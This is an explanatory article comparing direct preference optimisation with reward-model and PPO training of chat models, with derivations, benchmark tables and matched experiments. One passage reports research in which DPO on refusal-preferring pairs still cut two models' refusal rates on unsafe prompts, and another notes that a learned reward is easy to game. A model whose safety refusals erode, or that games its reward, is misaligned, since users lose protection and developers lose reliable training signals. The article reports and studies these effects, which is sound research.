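# Direct preference optimisation versus reward-model training: where open chat models get their gains, and how preference pairs are made

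## What preference tuning is and why the choice of method is disputed

Preference tuning is a stage of chat model training in which developers collect pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better, and adjust a model that can already answer questions so that it gives more answers like the better ones. In the older of the two main methods, they first train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the pairs imply, and then use reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards high scores. The newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have argued over which method to use since late 2023.

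### From pretrained model to chat model

A model fresh from pretraining continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention John McCain, an executive order on faith-based organisations, the governor of Florida and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. The model had learned the answer, but nothing in pretraining marks where an answer should stop.

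In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers, which teaches it the format of a conversation and the basics of following an instruction. The sets of examples have grown since *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for the field. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, used nine million examples. Chang, Cheng and colleagues treat SFT as the stage that builds most of the model's abilities, with later stages refining them.

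Preference tuning usually comes next. Lambert's textbook describes it as mostly about style and hard-to-quantify preferences, with a smaller gain in capabilities. Recent recipes then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer. In *Tülu 3*, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) made RLVR the last stage and gave the model a fixed reward for each answer the program confirmed as correct. This works for a sum or a word limit but not for a letter of condolence. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and verifiable rewards teach judgment.

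Developers disagree on the order of the stages and on whether all of them are needed. For their reasoning model in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) keep the sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR and report gains at each step. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). Chang and colleagues put six other stages between SFT and preference tuning, which they run last and with a reward model. They consider a learned judgment of open-ended answers the easiest kind of reward to game, so they want to expose the model to it as briefly as possible. The recipe in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes straight from SFT to verifiable rewards, because a program could check the answers to every training prompt and a reward model would only have added noise.

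A recent chat model's final score reflects several training stages, and preference tuning may account for a large or small part of it.

### What a preference pair records

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Lambert (2024) gives an example from a test set for reward models in the Stanford lecture *Life after DPO*. The prompt asks for a metaphor that uses stars. The chosen answer is "The stars were twinkling diamonds in the night sky." The rejected answer is "Her smile was as radiant as the full moon on a clear summer night." Both are fluent, and a hurried reader might prefer the second, but it uses the moon instead of stars.

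Developers collect preference pairs instead of paying people to write ideal answers partly because writing a good answer takes skill and time, while comparing two takes moments. A pair also includes an example of what to avoid. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in a small test, starting from a model that had been through one round of SFT. One copy got a second round of SFT on only the top-rated answers in a preference dataset, and another got DPO on pairs from the same dataset. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, the starting model scored 6.64, the copy with extra SFT scored 6.19, and the DPO copy scored 7.00. On AlpacaEval, a second chat test, the extra SFT again lowered the score, but DPO's gain (85.65 to 86.07 per cent) was well within the margin of error.

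Scores out of ten show how much better one answer is than another, but one rater's seven is another's five, even when both would pick the same winner. Lambert reports in a lecture that attempts to train on direct scores did not work, while pairs were easy to collect and did work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pairwise label may not show how strong the preference is. The label on the metaphor above would be the same if the rejected answer's only fault had been one clumsy adjective.

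Either people or an LLM judge, a language model used in their place, can mark which response in each pair is preferred. A judge is far cheaper, but any biases it has carry over into the pairs.

### The policy, the reference model and the reward model

Researchers call the chat model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training shifts probability from some answers to others.

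The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training, usually just after SFT. To keep the policy close to this copy, developers apply a KL penalty that grows as the two models' probabilities diverge.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on preference pairs until it usually gives the chosen answer the higher number. According to Lambert's lecture, a reward model typically agrees with the labels in test data only 65 to 75 per cent of the time. A policy pushed hard to maximise such a rough score will drift towards poor answers that score well, which is why the anchor is needed.

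In the older method, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that PPO keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. This makes PPO hard to run for a project with few GPUs. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. In its standard form, it generates no text during training and instead trains on a fixed set of pairs, making each chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

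### How the dispute arose in 2023

The large laboratories developed the combination of reward models and PPO. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed at the end of 2022, and most people in the field came to use the term reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for this procedure.

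Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford published DPO on 29 May 2023. The first model trained with it to draw much notice was Zephyr-7B, which Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released that October. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a strong small pretrained model, on synthetic conversations, then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with answers rated by GPT-4. They used no human labels, and a training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model with ten times the parameters that was trained with a great deal of human feedback.

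It was unclear whether DPO would work on a large model until 17 November 2023, when *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented Tülu 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with up to 70 billion parameters. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the project, wrote that month in *RLHF progress*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that the team copied Zephyr's settings directly and the first 70-billion-parameter run succeeded. The settings included a learning rate of 0.0000005, which was low enough to puzzle many practitioners.

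In a blog post, Ivison (2023) reported that the largest Tülu 2 model matched an early-2023 version of GPT-3.5 on Chatbot Arena, where users compare models on their own prompts. No open model tested there did better. The post also warned that DPO had made the answers longer and that a GPT-4 judge may give inflated scores to models trained on GPT outputs. The Arena result is stronger evidence than GPT-4 scores because it rests on human votes.

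Within days, critics objected that DPO involves no exploration, since the policy never tries out new answers to learn how good they are. Lambert had not heard of any commercial model trained with DPO, and knew of at least one company that had tried it and been disappointed. A second post, Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, from December 2023, reviewed the head-to-head evidence and found it thin. Starling's developers had chosen reinforcement learning after DPO gave them no significant improvement, but their starting model had already been through another form of preference training. In an Nvidia comparison, PPO did slightly better than DPO, but the DPO learning rate was 18 times the one that had worked for Zephyr. Lambert thought that Zephyr and Tülu 2 owed their success to data and the search for good settings, and that it was more or less chance that the open models that broke through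 had used DPO.

A year later, Lambert and colleagues called both models outdated on many measures. They still trained Tülu 3 with a variant of DPO because it was simple and efficient, and PPO would have taken more resources to investigate. That is a good reason to use DPO, but it isn't evidence that DPO gives a better model. Developers have still not settled on one method. Olmo 3 uses DPO, and Rufus-Air uses a reward model.

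### Three questions that people run together

In 2023 Zephyr, trained with DPO, outscored Llama 2 Chat, trained with PPO. The two also differed in pretrained model, SFT data and preference data, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Other comparisons in the same results table favour SFT alone or PPO. WizardLM 70B, which Tunstall and colleagues list as trained by SFT alone, beat Zephyr on MT-Bench with 7.71, and Xwin-LM 70B, trained with PPO, beat it on AlpacaEval by about five points.

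To find out which algorithm is better, researchers have to give both the same starting model and the same pairs, and tune the settings of each with equal care. Finding out how much the preference stage adds requires scores from one model before and after the stage, and the gain could be large for both algorithms or small for both. Zephyr's rise from 6.64 to 7.00 is a before-and-after comparison of this kind, and it has no bearing on PPO. A third question is what makes a set of pairs good: how many prompts it needs, how many pairs for each prompt, who should write the answers, and how far apart the two answers should be. Testing this means keeping the algorithm fixed and changing the data. If Lambert was right in 2023, this third question matters most for anyone building a model, but it got the least attention in the dispute.

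### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks recur in the experiments on all three questions.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Answer 805 varied questions, mostly requests for help | An LLM judge compares each answer with a baseline model's; version 2 adds a win rate corrected for length |
| IFEval | Obey instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs | A program checks the constraint |
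| GSM8K | Solve grade-school arithmetic word problems | Match with the known answer |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | Match with the known answer |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects | Answer key |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common human misconceptions | Answer key, in the multiple-choice form that the Zephyr and Tülu 3 teams report |

AlpacaEval differs from the other tests because its score depends on a judge's preferences, and judges tend to favour long answers. GPT-4 rated the answers in the UltraFeedback training data and also graded the chat tests on which Zephyr and Tülu 2 did so well. *RLHF progress* suggested counting this overlap as a form of contamination that is hard to measure. Tests with answer keys can be contaminated too. Some TruthfulQA questions were included in UltraFeedback as prompts, and both models had some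 of the best TruthfulQA scores in their class.

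## How each method turns the same pairs into a trained model

Reward-model training and DPO make the same assumption about how a rater chooses between two answers, and both aim to maximise the same quantity. DPO replaces the search for a high-scoring policy with a few lines of algebra. That algebra removes a term, which causes one of DPO's best-known faults.

### Turning choices into scores

A preference pair records only which answer won. To get from wins to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

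$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards leaves these chances unchanged, which DPO later exploits. The model can also recover some information about how strong a preference is, which a single label doesn't record. If raters choose the star metaphor over clumsy rivals 95 per cent of the time and over decent ones 60 per cent of the time, the fitted reward gaps are about 3 and 0.4.

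To build a reward model, developers usually copy the SFT model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so pairs ranked in the wrong order have the most influence on training. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made just one pass over the pairs at this stage.

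### The shared objective

Given a reward function, the policy $\pi$ should earn as much reward as it can without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL term is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over answers the policy generates. This penalty keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are most accurate. It also stops the policy from settling on one high-scoring answer and repeating it, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

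### One iteration of PPO

Ordinary gradient descent can't maximise this objective directly, because an answer is a series of discrete choices of tokens (words or pieces of words), and gradients can't pass through a discrete choice. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by trying answers and making the good ones more likely. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. To apply it to a language model, developers treat each token as a move in a game that ends when the answer does. The settings below come from Ivison and colleagues, who document their implementation in detail.

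An iteration begins with sampling. The policy answers a batch of 64 prompts, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities.

The reward model then scores each complete answer, and PPO assigns the score to the last token. Each token also receives a KL penalty, equal to β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. An answer that reaches the length limit before finishing gets a reward of −10, which teaches the policy to finish within the limit.

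A score for the whole answer doesn't show how much each token contributed, so developers estimate this with a value model, also called the critic. It predicts from a partial answer how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the reward that followed minus this prediction. Suppose the policy has written "The stars were" and the value model predicts 0.7. If the finished answer receives a reward of 1.2, the next token has an advantage of 0.5 and the update will make it more likely. If the reward is 0.3, the advantage is −0.4 and the update will make the token less likely. In practice developers use generalised advantage estimation, a smoothed version that mixes in the value model's predictions from later in the answer to reduce noise.

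Finally comes the update. For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The usual value of ε is 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 and turned out to have a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. If the advantage is negative, the benefit of lowering the probability stops at 0.08. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so if a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the objective still counts the full cost.

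Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit on the update, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best KL penalty used instead of clipping.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that wrote the current batch, while the penalty in the shared objective limits how far it drifts from the reference model over the whole run. Clipping may matter little for language models. Ivison and colleagues took one gradient step per batch. The new and old policies are identical when that step is computed, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. When they tried several passes over the same batch, training became unstable.

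PPO also updates the value model by minimising the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. It then discards the batch, and the updated policy generates another. A run in this setup takes about 900 gradient steps.

### Deriving DPO from the same objective

Researchers already knew that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best policy is

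$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The proof starts by dividing the objective by −β, so that maximising it becomes minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. This average equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_r$, minus $\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi_r$.

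The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 80 per cent and another 20 per cent, and the less likely answer has a reward 0.2 higher. The best policy raises that answer's probability to 23 per cent when β = 1 and to 65 per cent when β = 0.1.

The partition function, $Z(x)$, makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it means summing over every possible answer to the prompt. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) notes that vocabularies often exceed 50,000 tokens, and at that size there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. That is far too many to sum over, so nobody can build the best policy directly from the formula.

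Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, gives the DPO loss:

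$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by a scaled log-ratio of probabilities, β log(π_θ/π_ref), called the implicit reward. The reward margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

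Each training step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, weighted by β times σ(−margin). The sigmoid factor is 0.5 when the margin is zero, close to 1 when the policy has the pair badly in the wrong order, and close to 0 when the answers are far apart in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model's text could degenerate.

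"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested how well DPO optimises the objective it shares with PPO, using a task with a known reward. A GPT-2 model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. Across 22 runs with various methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own score instead of a learned reward model. PPO had the right target in that test, so its shortfall shows how hard the algorithm is to run well. On a more realistic task, summarising Reddit posts, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 per cent of comparisons. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

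### When the two methods share an optimum

The derivation leads both methods to the same policy only if several conditions hold. Raters must choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. β must be positive, and the reference model must give every answer a probability above zero, because reweighting can't raise a probability of zero. The policy must be flexible enough to represent the exact solution, and the reward model flexible enough to represent the true reward. There must also be enough pairs to determine the rewards, and each optimiser must reach its optimum.

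*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that both methods recover the true optimum when the policy and the reward model are expressive enough. When the policy can't represent that optimum, the methods can settle on different policies. This is a realistic worry because the best policy may be more complicated than the reward behind it, as when a policy has to write a proof that the reward model only has to recognise as good.

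Another problem is that most datasets contain each pair only once, with one label. The DPO loss on such a pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows, even if the rater's preference was slight. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also shows formally that when a condition behind the equivalence fails, a policy that stretches the margin beyond the true difference in reward has a lower DPO loss than the policy that is best under the shared objective. A reward model can overfit the same pairs, but PPO still applies a KL penalty to its scores. DPO has no separate penalty, because β only scales the log-ratios, and in practice developers also restrain the policy with low learning rates and few passes over the data.

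Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model generated the answers in each pair. They suggest that developers who reuse someone else's pairs, and don't have the model that generated them, first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and then use it as the reference model.

### Dividing by length

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, which means that length alone can create a margin. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01. A chosen answer of 200 tokens then has a log-ratio of 2, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of 1. With β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1, although the change per token is identical. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, written $|y|$:

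$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Both terms in the example now equal β × 0.01, so the margin is zero. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, gives the same reason for the change: with summed log-ratios, the reward gap partly reflects length instead of quality.

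*Limite 1B* and the Tülu 3 recipe of Lambert and colleagues both use a β of 5, the usual value for this form. Because the form divides by the answer's length in tokens, this is equivalent to the common β of 0.1 for a 50-token answer and to 0.01 for a 500-token answer.

Dividing by length isn't part of the derivation, so a length-normalised policy doesn't share PPO's optimum even when every condition holds. The case for it is practical, since length-normalised DPO was the only algorithm that improved on the starting model in the Tülu 3 team's early trials.

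Another way to deal with length is to divide by it, as the related method SimPO does. SimPO also drops the reference model. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, cut the longer answer to the length of the shorter one. They argue that the opening of an answer matters most, because early mistakes spoil what follows. Cutting an answer could reverse the ranking, but in their checks the ranking held for 91.4 to 98.5 per cent of pairs.

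### A worked example

The table shows how standard DPO with β = 0.1 processes one pair. An answer's log-ratio is the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

| State of the policy | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
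| Both down | −5 | −20 | 1.5 | 0.201 |

At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With log-ratios of +2 and −3, the chosen answer has become about 7 times more likely and the rejected one about 20 times less likely, which is what a developer would want. With −5 and −20, both answers have become less likely, the chosen one by a factor of about 148 and the rejected one by a factor of nearly 500 million. The margin is now three times as wide and the loss less than half as large, so this policy has the lowest loss in the table even though the chosen answer has become less likely.

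DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes, it doesn't constrain how likely either answer is or how the remaining probability is spread over other outputs. When both answers in the pair lose probability, other answers must gain it, because probabilities add up to one. The partition function in the exact solution accounts for these other answers, but it cancels out when the DPO loss is derived. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to this missing normalisation.

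Training can be working correctly even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Under the best policy, an answer's log-ratio is $(r - \beta \log Z(x))/\beta$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is a kind of average reward for the reference model's own answers, weighted towards the better ones. If a weak model wrote both answers in a pair, and the policy can already do better than either, the best policy makes both less likely than the reference model does. Whether a fall is good depends on which answers become more likely instead.

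### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss falls but the chosen answers become less likely on average. They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier researchers had attributed drops in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, or to interference among many training examples and tokens. To rule out these causes, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with answers one token long. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to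 prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03. This larger drop did no harm because the gains went to variants such as "yes" in lower case.

Their explanation rests on how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector that the model uses to compute its probability. A DPO step on a one-token pair favours tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so the remaining direction may have little to do with saying no, and the vector of a token with the opposite meaning can happen to point that way.

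For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which is higher when the model's internal states for the two answers overlap more. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, while in low-scoring groups that probability rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict these shifts.

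Displacement made two models refuse fewer unsafe requests after safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and had each model write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts. They marked refusals as better than compliance, but for more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant only to teach refusal, yet Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to compliant answers.

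Displacement seems to do less harm in general chat training. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many chat models, which suggests that it is often benign there. The risk is greatest when the two answers in a pair are nearly alike, which is common when a strong model writes both.

Displacement appears in training logs as a negative average implicit reward for the chosen answers. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, lists four measures: the average implicit reward of the chosen answers, the same for the rejected answers, the average margin, and the share of pairs in the right order. For the last row of the worked example, the log would show −0.5, −2.0, 1.5 and 100 per cent. Only the first figure shows the problem, since the margin and the share of correct pairs both look excellent. A developer has to read the model's new answers to find out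 whether the displacement is harmful. PPO has some protection against harmful displacement, because if bad answers become more likely, the policy soon produces them and the reward model scores them.

A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15 per cent of pairs gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Training on a separate set of human-labelled answers from a range of models also prevented the drop.

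The SFT term helps keep the chosen answer likely, but it doesn't limit how far the probability of the rejected answer can fall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) applied it with length-normalised DPO to Qwen3.5-4B. The chosen answers stayed about as likely as under the reference model, while the probability of each token in the rejected answers fell by a factor of about 1.2 million on average.

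Discarding 85 to 95 per cent of a dataset is also a serious drawback, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, uses them for supervised fine-tuning instead. On Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, MixDPO scored higher than both DPO with an added likelihood term and Cal-DPO, another remedy for displacement. Displacement tends to be benign on chat data like this, so the result doesn't show that MixDPO would have preserved the refusals. Other proposals change the training objective. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term that keeps the total probability of the two answers steady, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a different measure of distance.

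### Memory and computation

PPO needs at least four models at once, as *RLHF Workflow* noted. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) left full fine-tuning with PPO out of its experiments "due to its extreme cost". *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) breaks down the memory and computation required. A model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen model takes 2. Reading a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and reading it and updating the model takes about 6.

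The table applies these figures to models that are all assumed to have 7 billion parameters. It leaves out the working memory for the text itself.

| | Reward model and PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stage beforehand | Train the reward model on the pairs | None |
| Models in training | Policy and value model | Policy |
| Frozen models | Reference model and reward model | Reference model |
| Memory for the models | About 252 GB | About 126 GB |
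| New text during training | An answer to every prompt | None |
| Operations per parameter for each answer token, apart from writing it | About 20 | About 8 |

PPO's 20 operations cover a reading by each of the four models and an update of two of them. They don't include writing the answers, which is slow because a model produces tokens one at a time. Writing took more than 95 per cent of the training time in Ivison and colleagues' runs, but that share depends on the setup. In *Unlocking the Critic*, updating the value model alone took about a quarter of each step.

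Developers can reduce DPO's memory needs further. The reference model is frozen and the pairs are fixed, so the log-probabilities it assigns to the answers never change. To train their 70-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues computed these values in advance and then removed the reference model from memory. In the table's example, this would bring the total down to about 112 GB. They also ran the chosen and rejected answers through the policy separately instead of in one double-sized batch, which saved more memory. The training losses were almost identical to the standard version's. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same caching for its DPO runs. With PPO, developers can't compute these values in advance, because the answers don't exist until the policy generates them.

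## Which method gives the better model in matched tests

PPO takes far more compute to run than DPO, so developers want to know whether it produces a better model. A fair test uses the same starting model, preference pairs and tuning effort for both methods. PPO's prompts should also come from those pairs, since extra prompts would give it material that DPO never sees. Researchers often fail to tune both methods equally, and settings can change a score more than the choice of algorithm does.

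### Tülu 2 on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues ran the most careful comparison in 2024. They trained the SFT version of the Llama 2-based Tülu 2 13B on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs to match UltraFeedback; only the Chatbot Arena set was smaller, at 20,465. For each PPO run, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and reused their prompts. They tuned both methods in pilot runs on two of the datasets, trying three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and four KL penalty strengths and several batch sizes for PPO. They scored every model on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

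| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (forum votes) | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF (human raters) | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
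| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, and its overall lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The two methods scored nearly the same on instruction following and factual knowledge.

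Part of PPO's coding lead arises because DPO lowered the starting model's coding score of 45.1 on three of the five datasets, while PPO raised it slightly on all five. PPO's safety lead comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets taken together, DPO was very slightly safer. Nectar contributed most to PPO's deficit in truthfulness. On UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, PPO was ahead in truthfulness too.

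Ivison and colleagues also noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to write out their working on reasoning and maths problems, which may explain their lead in reasoning.

PPO's 0.7-point lead is small. PPO on UltraFeedback scored 62.2 in this comparison but 61.7 in a separate speed test with the same setup, so rerunning an experiment may shift the average by nearly as much as changing the algorithm. PPO's win on every dataset is more convincing than the size of its lead. PPO also won a repeat on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback and the same settings, averaging 64.9 against 64.1 for the DPO model and 61.3 for the SFT model.

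### What a larger reward model adds

PPO, unlike DPO, can use a better reward model. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback alone or on a mix of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. They first had each reward model pick one of 16 answers that the SFT model gave to each question, and measured how much this raised the score. They then ran PPO on the 13B policy with each reward model.

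| Reward model | Gain from picking the best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, six datasets | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, six datasets | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

When trained on UltraFeedback, the 70B reward model was much better at evaluating responses than the 13B one. Using it in PPO mainly improved arithmetic, raising GSM8K by 5 points but the overall average by only 0.6. The runs with 70B reward models also used a weaker KL penalty, which suited them better, so some of this gain may come from that change. Training the 13B reward model on the larger mix made it better at evaluating responses but made the resulting chat model slightly worse.

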